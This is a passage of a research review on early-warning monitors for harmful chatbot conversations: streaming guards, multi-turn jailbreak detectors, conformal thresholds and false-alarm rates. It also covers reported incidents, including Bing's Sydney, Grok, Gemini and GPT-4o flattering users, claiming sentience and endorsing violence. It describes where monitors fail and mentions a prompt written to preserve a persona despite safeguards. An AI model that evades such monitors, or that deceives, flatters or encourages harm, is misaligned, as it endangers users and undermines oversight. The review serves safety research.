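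Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found in *HaloGuard 2.0* that such a guard can seem to give early warning when it is really classifying the user's request. They tested their first version on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Stopped only the harmful answer | 13.9% |
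| Stopped both | 45.8% |
| Stopped neither | 40.4% |
| Stopped only the safe answer | 0% |

When this guard stopped a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began. That lead is less impressive because the guard also stopped many of the safe answers. It probably made these mistakes because 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could learn to ignore how an answer developed.

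Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy on matched pairs, including many answers that turned harmful midway, and averaged its weights with those of the original. The released guard stops an answer if it rates one token at least 97.5% likely to be unsafe, or two tokens in a row at least 70% likely. Across six standard tests, it caught 80.5% of harmful answers and stopped 14.3% of safe ones. Its average F1 score was 83.6, about the same as the best guards that wait for the complete answer.

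That score counts a harmful answer as caught even if the guard stopped it late. Stopping answers at the right time was harder. In an earlier round of training, the averaged guard had a recall of only 47.6% on answers that turned harmful midway. The retrained copy alone reached 72.6%, but its F1 score on the standard tests was almost five points lower. A company worried about sudden reversals might accept the lower F1 score.

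Other guards are trained on labels that mark where the harm begins, which developers find by resampling. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, developers generated continuations from every point in a harmful answer and marked the earliest point from which most were unsafe. In Gus's reply, that would be around the word "never". A guard trained on such labels could in principle stop the reply before the insult is complete, but only if it recognized that point from the text so far.

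Any text between the start of the harm and the stop may already be on the user's screen, as *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) also points out. Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of output for the most serious risks. Stopping late matters less for a poison recipe, which is useless without its later steps, than for an insult, which can hurt within half a dozen words. Their guard wouldn't stop Gus's insults, because its rules treat a rude answer as safe unless it helps someone cause harm.

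## Tests of early-warning detectors on multi-turn jailbreaks

A guard that cuts off Gus's ninth reply partway through acts only after the reply has begun. Detectors for multi-turn jailbreaks are meant to act at least one message earlier, and their developers have begun to measure how much earlier they do. These detectors try to predict a different kind of event from Gus's outburst, because the user in a jailbreak is deliberately working toward a harmful answer.

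### The moment the model gives in

Yan and colleagues, who published the SafeDream detector in April 2026, measured how early an alarm came relative to the point when the attack succeeded. They called this the compliance point and defined it as the first reply that at least two of three classifiers labeled harmful. The classifiers (HarmBench, MD-Judge and GPT-4o) received each reply without the rest of the conversation.

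The attacks came from three collections. XGuard-Train, the main one, has about 30,000 conversations of around five turns each, covering 13 kinds of risk. SafeDialBench has 4,000 conversations in two languages, and SafeMTData has 1,700 somewhat longer ones. For each attack, the test included a harmless conversation on the same topic. All the attacks targeted Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

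The table gives the range of results for each kind of method across the three collections.

| Method | Lead (turns) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 1.06 to 1.20 | 6.6% to 8.0% |
| Three models retrained to resist attacks (a refusal counts as an alarm) | 0.23 to 0.55 | 4.2% to 9.4% |
| Five guard models that judge each turn alone | −0.89 to −0.07 | 11.5% to 23.8% |

SafeDream raised its alarm roughly one message before the one that got the harmful reply, and it caught 89% of the attacks in XGuard-Train. The guard models were late partly because of the text they classified. WildGuard, for example, classified the model's replies, so it couldn't flag an attack until a reply looked harmful.

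The lead also depends heavily on the rule that two of the three classifiers must flag a reply for it to count as compliance. If one is enough, SafeDream's lead on XGuard-Train falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53, meaning its alarm comes about a turn and a half after compliance. Replies in these attacks seem to get worse gradually, since one classifier flags them more than two turns before a second does.

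This suggests that the text alone contained an earlier sign, though that sign was an already somewhat harmful reply. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first flag from any of the three classifiers would have been roughly 2.6 turns ahead of the compliance point. If it could act only from the next message on, it would still have had a lead of 1.6 turns, more than SafeDream had. It would have raised no false alarms in this test, but only because Yan and colleagues had regenerated every harmless conversation that a classifier flagged. On real conversations, it might raise a great many false alarms.

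SafeDream's early warnings come from the model's activations, so they aren't evidence that the text itself gives a warning. Before each reply, SafeDream takes the activations from one of Qwen's layers and reduces them to 69 numbers. Five are projections onto directions connected with refusing requests, and the other 64 are features learned in training. A small network turns these numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The score may partly measure how close Qwen is to complying. The same text might produce a lower score on a model that is harder to jailbreak, and a text-only monitor can't detect that difference.

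### Adding up weak evidence

A single risk score is noisy, so SafeDream combines the scores with CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954 for noticing when a process has changed. It keeps a running total *G*, which starts at zero. After each turn it updates the total to

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + log[*r*ₜ / (1 − *r*ₜ)] − κ),

where *r*ₜ is the latest risk score and κ is a baseline, the average of the logarithm term in harmless conversations. The total therefore rises when a turn looks riskier than usual and falls when it looks safer, but never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

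In this invented example, the baseline is −2 and the threshold is 3.

| Turn | Risk score | Logarithm term | Change after subtracting the baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.39 | +0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.85 | +1.15 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | +2.00 | 3.77 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +0.41 | +2.41 | 6.17 |

The alarm comes at turn 4, whereas a monitor that looked at each turn separately and waited for a score above 0.5 would have raised it at turn 5. An isolated odd message has less effect on the total, which would have fallen from 1.77 to 0.82 if the score had dropped to 0.05 after turn 3.

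The method suits gradual drift much better than a reversal. If the scores before Gus's first eight replies were all 0.1, the total would still be zero when the user mentioned the sister. The score before the ninth reply would then have to reach 0.73 on its own to raise an alarm.

The baseline can also be wrong for a particular product. Suppose harmless conversations on a companion app typically have a risk score of 0.2, perhaps because people talk about loneliness and quarrels. With the baseline from the example, each turn adds 0.61, and the monitor raises a false alarm at turn 5. A company would have to measure the baseline on its own harmless conversations, perhaps separately for each character.

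### Simulating two futures

When the running total approaches the threshold, SafeDream simulates what might happen next. A small network predicts how the 69 numbers would change in response to a user's message, without generating any text, and SafeDream runs it three turns ahead. Eight runs use messages picked at random from known attacks, and eight use messages from harmless conversations. If the total ends up much higher in the attack runs, SafeDream raises the alarm at once.

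This measures how vulnerable the conversation is, not how likely the user is to attack. One more adversarial message might draw a harmful reply from the model, even if the user would never send one. It is also the reverse of the selective waiting that Kim and colleagues tested on Reddit, which used simulated replies to hold back an alarm.

Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the test on XGuard-Train.

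| Version | Lead (turns) | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| No simulated futures | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Simulated attacks only, with no harmless runs to compare | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| No running total | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| No refusal directions | 0.33 | 78.8% | 15.5% |
| No network to predict the next state | 0.30 | 83.0% | 9.8% |

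The simulated futures account for about half of the lead. Without harmless runs for comparison, they make one in four harmless conversations look dangerous, because almost any conversation looks bad if the next three messages are attacks. Dropping the running total lengthens the lead to 1.49 turns but nearly doubles the false alarms.

Removing the simulations raises the false positive rate from 7.9% to 10.2%, which is puzzling because, under the decision rule, simulations can only add alarms. The threshold or the training presumably changed too, so it is harder to tell how much of the difference in lead comes from the simulations.

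SafeDream's performance depended a good deal on the order of the turns. Its AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633 when the researchers shuffled them, although part of that drop may be because shuffled conversations are unlike anything in its training data.

### Detectors that read only the words

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no access to the model. It turns each user message into a vector and updates a running summary of the conversation. On a test set of 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, it caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations.

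The average alarm came at turn 4.24, in attacks with a median length of seven turns. The test didn't record when the model complied, so it doesn't show whether the alarms came before compliance, or by how much. An early average can also be misleading if the detector misses most attacks. Another detector in the same test, Qwen3Guard, raised its alarms at turn 3.12 on average but caught only 36% of the attacks, probably because it detected mainly the blatant ones.

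The harmless conversations were also easy to tell apart from the attacks because they came from different collections, and half of them were exercises in calling software functions or following instructions. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognizing the type of data. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher F1 score of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations, with half the false positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7. However, its detector classifies whole conversations, so the score doesn't show how early the detector could have raised an alarm.

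Results conflict on whether a monitor works better when it reads the whole conversation. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a detector that judged each user message alone raised false alarms in 51.2% of harmless conversations. When it also had the user's earlier messages, the rate fell to 22.0% and it missed slightly fewer attacks. But a long stretch of harmless text can make the few relevant lines harder to detect. In the test by Albrethsen and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.42 with the whole conversation and 0.51 with only the last five turns.

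*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dilution in a detector that uses the model's internals. The detector computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely, and compares this with the typical pattern for harmful requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.81 when it scored each user message separately and 0.74 when it scored them all together. With Qwen2.5-7B, it worked best on the full text, but its AUROC was still only 0.59.

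Sheta and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, a detector that reads only text, giving it only the user's messages. Its AUROC was 0.45 on attacks that people had written and 0.15 on successful automated ones, so it usually rated the automated attackers' messages as safer than those of ordinary users. Sheta and colleagues point out that Llama Guard was designed to read replies too, so this isn't a fair test of it. Still, the result suggests that a text-only monitor should read both sides, because in the automated attacks the harmful content typically appeared only in the model's replies.

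The most worrying result for anyone planning to use such a detector is how often it flags harmless conversations. Sheta and colleagues first set the alarm threshold of their gradient-based detector using 183 short, tidy chats about subjects like cooking and travel, all written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that threshold, the detector flagged 8.7% of these chats, but it flagged 90.9% of 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. A few of those alarms may have been right, because the sample included some jailbreak attempts, but most of the difference arises because real people's chats contain role-play, strong emotions and questions on touchy subjects.

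SafeDream's harmless test conversations were also synthetic, and they had already passed three classifiers. Its false positive rate was about 8% in the test, but could therefore be much higher on a companion app, where role-play and strong emotions are central.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to choose a detection threshold that guarantees a minimum share of attacks stopped. Most detectors come with a threshold that worked well on a test set. To use the *Conf-Guard* method, a company first chooses the share of attacks it wants to stop, say 90%, and then needs a set of known attacks, each labeled with the first reply that the user should not have seen.

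Suppose it has 99 such attacks:

1. A detector gives every turn of every attack a safety score, with low scores for suspicious turns.
2. For each attack, the company finds the loosest threshold that would have stopped the conversation before the user saw the harmful reply.
3. It sorts the 99 thresholds from loosest to strictest and uses the 90th.

If a new attack is of the same kind as the 99 known ones, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. A threshold that stops 90 of the known attacks therefore has at least a 90% chance of stopping the new one. With *n* known attacks and a target of γ, the threshold must stop at least (*n* + 1)γ of them. Nine known attacks are enough for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the threshold would have to stop more attacks than are known, so the only way to guarantee the target is to halt every conversation.

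The guarantee covers only attacks and places no limit on false alarms, so a system that halts every conversation satisfies it. The system halts fewer harmless conversations when the detector's scores separate them more clearly from attacks. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem combined existing classifiers with a measure of how unusual a turn is compared with harmless ones, which usually reduced false alarms.

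The table shows the trade-off in two of their tests, both using WildGuard as the classifier. In the synthetic test, one language model attacked another. The other test used attacks written by people and harmless conversations from WildChat. In both, the researchers instructed the target model to comply, so that nearly all the protection had to come from the detector.

| Harmless conversations halted | Synthetic attacks that got through | Human-written attacks that got through |
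|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% | 75.3% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 19.1% |

The last column is imprecise because the test included only 89 human-written attacks, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be due to chance. At a 5% false refusal rate, the guarantee was 97% for the synthetic attacks and only 44.5% for the human-written ones. The mathematics was equally valid in both cases, but the scores were much less informative about the human-written attacks.

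The system can check a finished reply before showing it to the user, so it doesn't need advance warning. It guarantees a halt no later than the first harmful reply, which a detector that can't predict harmful replies could also achieve. The researchers also tested a version that has to decide from the user's message, before the model replies. That version let through 58.4% of the human-written attacks at the same 5% false refusal rate.

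The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that new attacks resemble the known ones. Formally, the old and new conversations must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The condition doesn't apply to turns within a conversation, so an attacker can change approach halfway through without violating it. But attackers who are stopped try something else next time and tell others what worked, so later attacks won't be drawn at random from the same pool as earlier ones. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested the effect of new strategies by setting the threshold with ten attack strategies and then using three others. The guarantee held in most cases but occasionally failed. The same system had written all 13 kinds of attack, so a real change of method could weaken the guarantee more.

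A companion that turns on its user unprompted is in some ways an easier case. Nobody is trying to get around the monitor, so future hostile turns may well resemble past ones as long as the company keeps the same model and system prompt. The company would need a few dozen real examples of Gus turning hostile, each with the moment marked. But the guarantee would be an average over all hostile turns. If one in twenty came without any cue, a monitor that acted on early signs could miss every one of these and still meet a 95% guarantee.

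### What the error rates mean in a million conversations

In most of these tests, at least a fifth of the conversations are attacks. In ordinary use, they are presumably much rarer. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of those with SafeDream's false positive rate of 7.9%. Out of a million conversations:

- 1,000 go wrong, and the monitor catches 900 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and the monitor raises an alarm in about 78,900 of them.
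- The precision is 900 / 79,800, or about 1.1%.

Catching every attack would barely improve precision, which would still be under 1.3%. Precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, as the next table shows for the same million conversations and 900 correct alarms.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90.9% (the threshold that failed on WildChat) | 908,000 | 0.1% |
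| 7.9% (SafeDream on XGuard-Train) | 78,900 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.09% | 900 | 50% |

The monitor would need a false positive rate almost 90 times lower than SafeDream's for half of its alarms to be correct. It would also have to maintain that rate in conversations far longer than the five turns typical of XGuard-Train, even though every message is another chance for a false alarm.

An alarm with a precision of 1.1% still narrows the search. A flagged conversation has about a 1 in 90 chance of being bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all conversations, and the flagged 8% contain 90% of the bad ones. Whether this is useful depends on how the company responds to an alarm.

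### Responses that are cheap enough

At this rate, ending the conversation is the least defensible response, though it is the most obvious, because the company would cut off about 88 harmless conversations for every bad one. On a companion app, many of the people in those harmless conversations would be lonely or upset, and cutting them off without explanation could hurt them.

At three minutes per alarm, human reviewers would need about 4,000 hours to read all 79,800 conversations, or more than four hours for each real case. They would also be reading tens of thousands of private chats in which nothing had happened.

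A second automated check is much cheaper, and the user never notices it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its alarms only trigger another check. The final version, which uses activations as well as text, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

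*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. A probe on the activations classifies the clear cases, and a language model handles the uncertain ones. The language model handled less than 10% of the cases, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. But the researchers say they haven't fully solved the problem of multi-turn conversations.

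In the example above, suppose a second check keeps 90% of the correct alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 810 correct alarms and 789 false ones, a precision of 51%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two checks are independent, when a conversation that wrongly triggers the first is more likely than average to wrongly trigger the second. Detecting weapons requests is also easier than monitoring Gus would be, because nerve agents rarely come up in innocent conversations, while nearly everyone who uses a companion app talks about their family.

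Another option is to change the reply slightly instead of refusing. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model to write an assessment before each answer. The model lists any signs of manipulation, rates both an innocent and a hostile explanation of what the user wants, and gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers with limits at 3, and declines at 4 or 5. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model. The trained model still complied with 93.3% of requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless.

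The middle level is the useful one here because a slightly more careful answer does little harm if the alarm is false. The signs would need adjusting for a companion app, though, because one of the model's 11 signs is rapport-building, which is what Gus's users are there to do. The signs also describe the user's behavior, so they wouldn't detect a persona that had become possessive by itself.

Albrethsen and colleagues suggest tightening controls as the risk rises, for example by cutting off a model's access to sensitive data without ending the session. For Gus, the company might switch on safeguards that are too expensive or intrusive to run all the time. It could hold back each reply until a stricter guard had checked it, or cap the activations for the rest of the conversation. If the alarm was false, Gus's replies would be slightly slower and blander. An early alarm also has an advantage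 over one that arrives with the harmful reply, because the safeguards would already be running when that reply came.

The acceptable response also depends on the harm. When an alarm is raised because a user may be in danger of suicide, it is reasonable to show a crisis line number to 88 people who don't need it in order to reach one who does. But users would probably learn to ignore the number if it appeared every few messages.

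### When there is no earlier turn

If the model complies at turn *c*, the longest possible lead is *c* − 1 turns, from an alarm at the first message. The 149 successful automated attacks that Sheta and colleagues collected had a median of three user messages, so even a perfect detector would typically have had a lead of at most two turns.

If the first message is enough to break the model, a detector has no earlier turns to read and cannot warn in advance. A monitor can still block the reply if it recognizes the message as an attack, which is often easier than following a long conversation. In a test of single-message jailbreaks, DeepContext caught every attack, and 95% of its alarms were correct. But if the first message is innocent and the persona's first reply is already hostile, there are no warning signs in the user's words or the persona's history. In the CompanionSafe experiments,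 16% of the conversations that turned harmful did so in the first reply.

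## Reports and chat logs from deployed chatbots

Researchers generated or selected most of the conversations in these detector tests. Chatbots in public use have also become hostile toward people without anyone scripting it. But people usually publish these conversations because they went wrong, so the published cases lack matched conversations that stayed friendly.

### What came before the best-known cases

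Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to its Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its developers' code name for the project. Its most famous conversation was a two-hour exchange with *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots from people who were testing the chatbot's limits. He asked the chatbot whether it had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the parts of ourselves that we suppress. According to Fox News, it answered that if it had one, it would feel tired of being confined to chat mode. It also said it wanted to steal nuclear codes and told Roose that his spouse didn't love him.

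The question about a shadow self was a visible warning sign because it invited the chatbot to describe a darker character. A monitor could have flagged the question before the chatbot replied. The question explains the chatbot's dark fantasies better than it explains the declarations of love, which the interviewer at The Ringer called "unilaterally romantic".

Other testers did far less to provoke Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insisted the year was 2022 and told people who corrected it to "change their attitude". Only the chatbot's mistake and the users' corrections preceded this hostility. Users often correct chatbots, so a monitor that treated corrections as a warning sign would raise many false alarms.

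Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft then limited sessions to five turns, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. A turn limit doesn't require detecting warning signs, but it assumes that longer conversations are riskier, and later evidence on that is mixed.

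The user's steering was much more obvious in a 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as people planning violent attacks and took ten commercial chatbots through four stages of escalation. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Johnson and Huo reproduce part of a conversation in which DeepSeek-V3 advised a supposed teenager on long-range rifles after the user had named a political target, and signed off with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" A monitor that checked the persona's tone for hostility would have found only cheerfulness in this example, although the user's messages made the danger clear.

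An operator can also cause a persona to turn adversarial. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok adopted an extremist persona and posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed a change to the bot's instructions. Such instructions don't normally appear in the conversation users see, so a monitor that read only the conversation would have missed the most informative text. xAI could have tested the new instructions before release by replaying old conversations under them.

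Neither explanation is known to apply to the threat that Google's Gemini made to a student in November 2024, which Li and colleagues cite. The published conversation consists of homework questions and ordinary answers up to the threat. Of these cases, this one is most like Gus's ninth reply. Resampling Gemini's reply from the same point could have shown whether the homework conversation had raised the risk of a threat at all, but Google has since replaced the model.

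### Chat histories from 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied whole chat histories instead of single episodes. They used a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organization, to recruit people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The final collection has 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. GPT-4o was the model for 81% of the messages where the model is known.

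The researchers left out histories that showed no sign of delusions, so the collection has no comparison group of people who came to no harm. Two participants supplied 48% of the messages.

These chatbots flattered their users, claimed to be sentient and agreed with users who believed, for example, that they had invented faster-than-light travel. They were seldom hostile to users, though they occasionally encouraged violence or self-harm. The study therefore mostly measures how a persona reinforces false beliefs, which is harmful but differs from Gus's sudden cruelty.

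The team defined 28 kinds of message, called codes. Some apply to users, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to chatbots, such as claiming to have feelings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and rated each code's fit from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, but some codes, including those about harm, required at least 9.

To check the labels, human raters judged 560 messages. The model's labels agreed with the majority of three raters 77.9% of the time, but half of the messages were drawn from those it had already marked as matches. Among the 280 messages that the researchers picked at random, the raters confirmed only 19 of the model's 49 matches. Most codes are rare, so wrong matches easily outnumber right ones.

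The histories also omit some of what the model had read. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply. Moore and colleagues had to follow one branch and drop the rest. They also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can influence the replies. Any cue in that text would be missing from the analysis.

### What came before the harmful replies

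Two of the researchers read every message that the software had labeled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by confusing the two figures.)

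One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. It kept a loyal, romantic tone while endorsing an attack.

The reported rates of encouragement may be too high. Software labeled the chatbots' replies, and nobody checked all of them by hand. When raters reviewed ten replies labeled as facilitating violence, they agreed with three of the labels. The result was the same for self-harm. Still, a monitor has a clear reason to check the chatbot's next reply when a user announces a plan to kill someone.

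Gentler messages also tended to come shortly before worrying replies. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient, compared with the average across the whole collection. These ratios don't show that the user's message led to the chatbot's replies, because in a conversation that has been romantic for hours, nearly every message from either side follows a romantic one.

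The summaries of individual histories describe more of the beginnings, many of which were ordinary. One person asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and became attached to a character in it. A third was discussing physics and, after an erroneous explanation from the chatbot, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. So many people ask for career advice or help with a screenplay that these openings would be useless as warning signs. A monitor would need to detect something between the opening and the outcome, such as the screenwriter starting to address the character as a real person.

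### What past harm predicts

Johnson and Huo reanalyzed 207,443 chatbot replies to the same 19 people to test their account of tipping. They used the existing labels to estimate how three features of a conversation affected the odds that the next reply would be undesirable.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies those odds. An odds ratio of 2.7 turns 1 to 9 into 2.7 to 9, or a 23% risk. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference.

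| Predictor | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | What a 10% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 (3.48 to 6.42) | 34% |
| The user's preceding message was undesirable | 2.70 (1.75 to 4.18) | 23% |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.17) | 10% |

Johnson and Huo published their prediction in April 2025, eleven months before the study appeared, which counts in the prediction's favor. They argue that the order of the three results fits only an account like theirs and rules out explanations based on fatigue in long chats, the latest message alone, or topics that persist.

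That conclusion is too strong because the first two odds ratios aren't directly comparable. One is for whether the user's message is undesirable, and the other is for a share, which can rise by any amount. If 4.73 is the effect of a rise from 0% to 100% undesirable content, a rise from 10% to 30% would multiply the odds by only 1.36.

Differences between conversations could produce a similar result without any tipping. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being undesirable in half of all conversations and a 50% chance in the other half, regardless of what came before. A conversation with ten undesirable replies out of twenty almost certainly belongs to the second group, so its next reply has about a 50% chance of being undesirable. Earlier replies therefore predict later ones well, even though they don't influence them.

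Johnson and Huo partly address this by shuffling the labels within each conversation. Undesirable replies were next to each other more often in the real order than in any of 100 shuffled versions, so some clustering exists within conversations, but the correlation between neighboring replies was small (0.09). Topics that come and go would cause some clustering, and so might the labeling, because the software labeled each reply using the three preceding messages as context.

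Past harm can't predict a persona's first harmful reply, which is its main limitation for early warning. Until that reply, the share of the persona's replies that were harmful is zero, as it is in a conversation that never goes wrong. After eight friendly messages, Gus would get the same reading as a gardener who stays kind for years. A high odds ratio for past harm means that harmful replies tend to continue once they have begun.

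The user's preceding message is a more promising sign, because it can be alarming even before the persona has done anything wrong. However, the warning would come in the same turn as the undesirable reply, and the ratio of 2.7 combines first undesirable replies with later ones. To separate them, researchers could discard everything after the first undesirable reply in each conversation, then compare the text before that reply with the same stage of conversations that had no undesirable replies.

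### Who keeps a delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same people's histories to estimate how long each side influences the other. In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes further ones more likely, and this effect fades at a steady rate. If its half-life is *h* turns, the fraction left after *k* turns is 2^(−*k*/*h*). When another such message arrives before the effect has faded, the effects add up.

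| Influence | Half-life of one push (turns) | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later replies | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The user's influence on the chatbot had by far the largest coefficient, but it shrank by almost four-fifths with each further reply. The influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages was weaker at first but lasted longer and accumulated, partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of messages, compared with 15% for users.

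If the estimates reflect real influence, a monitor that raises an alarm only after the first delusional reply could still prevent many later ones. The company might delete that reply from the context or start a fresh conversation, so that the model no longer has its own delusional words to stay consistent with. The alarm would have a negative lead by the usual measure because it follows the first bad reply, but it would still come before most of the harm. Mehta and colleagues similarly recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply.

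But the study's data show only the order of messages. A user who spends an evening discussing a theory of consciousness will get many related replies in a row, and the statistical model may wrongly attribute some of that persistence to the chatbot's own earlier replies. Researchers could settle the question without endangering users by replaying recorded conversations with the first delusional reply removed and seeing how later replies change.

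### Replaying the same text

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) already provides most of what such an experiment needs. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the participants, gave each tested model the real text up to a user's message, and had it write the next reply. After scoring that reply, they returned to the original text for the next message, so one bad reply couldn't lead to another. They had chosen each stretch for a particular delusion-related behavior, and the table shows how often the models' replies had that behavior.

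| Source of the replies | Share with the behavior |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it showed the behavior much less often when given the same visible text again. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers had picked stretches where the behavior occurred, and a second randomly sampled reply will often not show it. The original chatbots may also have had system instructions or memories of other conversations that the replay lacked. Either way, someone reading these histories would tend to overestimate how strongly the text predicted the reply that followed.

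Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 received the same text, but one was more than four times as likely to respond badly. A warning sign that was reliable for GPT-4o in 2025 might therefore be a poor predictor for its successors, and a company would have to retest it on each new model.

The replays also give some evidence against the finding that length makes no difference. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the tested model failed to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, even after adjusting for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown it. The effect on facilitating harm was indistinguishable from zero.

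These results don't necessarily contradict those of Johnson and Huo, who compared long and short conversations as they naturally occurred. The replays instead varied how much of one troubled conversation the model could read, so the extra messages added more of the user's beliefs and distress as well as more words. Adding the same amount of harmless chat, as Ding and colleagues did with filler text when they measured tone, would show whether length itself matters. Until someone does that, Microsoft's limit of five turns looks like a reasonable precaution, though it may help mostly by cutting off a troubled history rather than by reducing length.

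### Words that recur in changed personas

People who read many of these conversations notice a shared vocabulary. Moore and colleagues used a single code for talk of awakening, emergence and consciousness, and every participant used such themes at least four times. In all but one chat history, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Adele Lopez's 2025 post on "parasitic" AI personas describes a similar vocabulary, including spirals and recursion.

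A monitor can use these words as an early warning of a persona change only if they appear before it. A chatbot that announces its awakening has already departed from the Assistant persona, so the announcement is a symptom of the change. It could still be an early sign of something worse, such as encouraging the user to cut off friends, but showing this requires evidence about the order of events. Lopez's examples come largely from personas that had already changed, and the Stanford study mainly reports which codes occur within a few messages of each other.

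In one chat history, the textual sign clearly came before the behavior. A user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, and the chatbot wrote one describing a character who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this into new conversations, where the chatbot then claimed "emergent behavior". A monitor could have recognized the pasted text at the start of each new chat, much as it would detect a known jailbreak, but this wouldn't help with a persona that changed without such a prompt.

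Some of the codes also predict how long a conversation will last. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was over 50% longer. This could help a company find people who are becoming absorbed in a chat, though a long conversation isn't harmful in itself.

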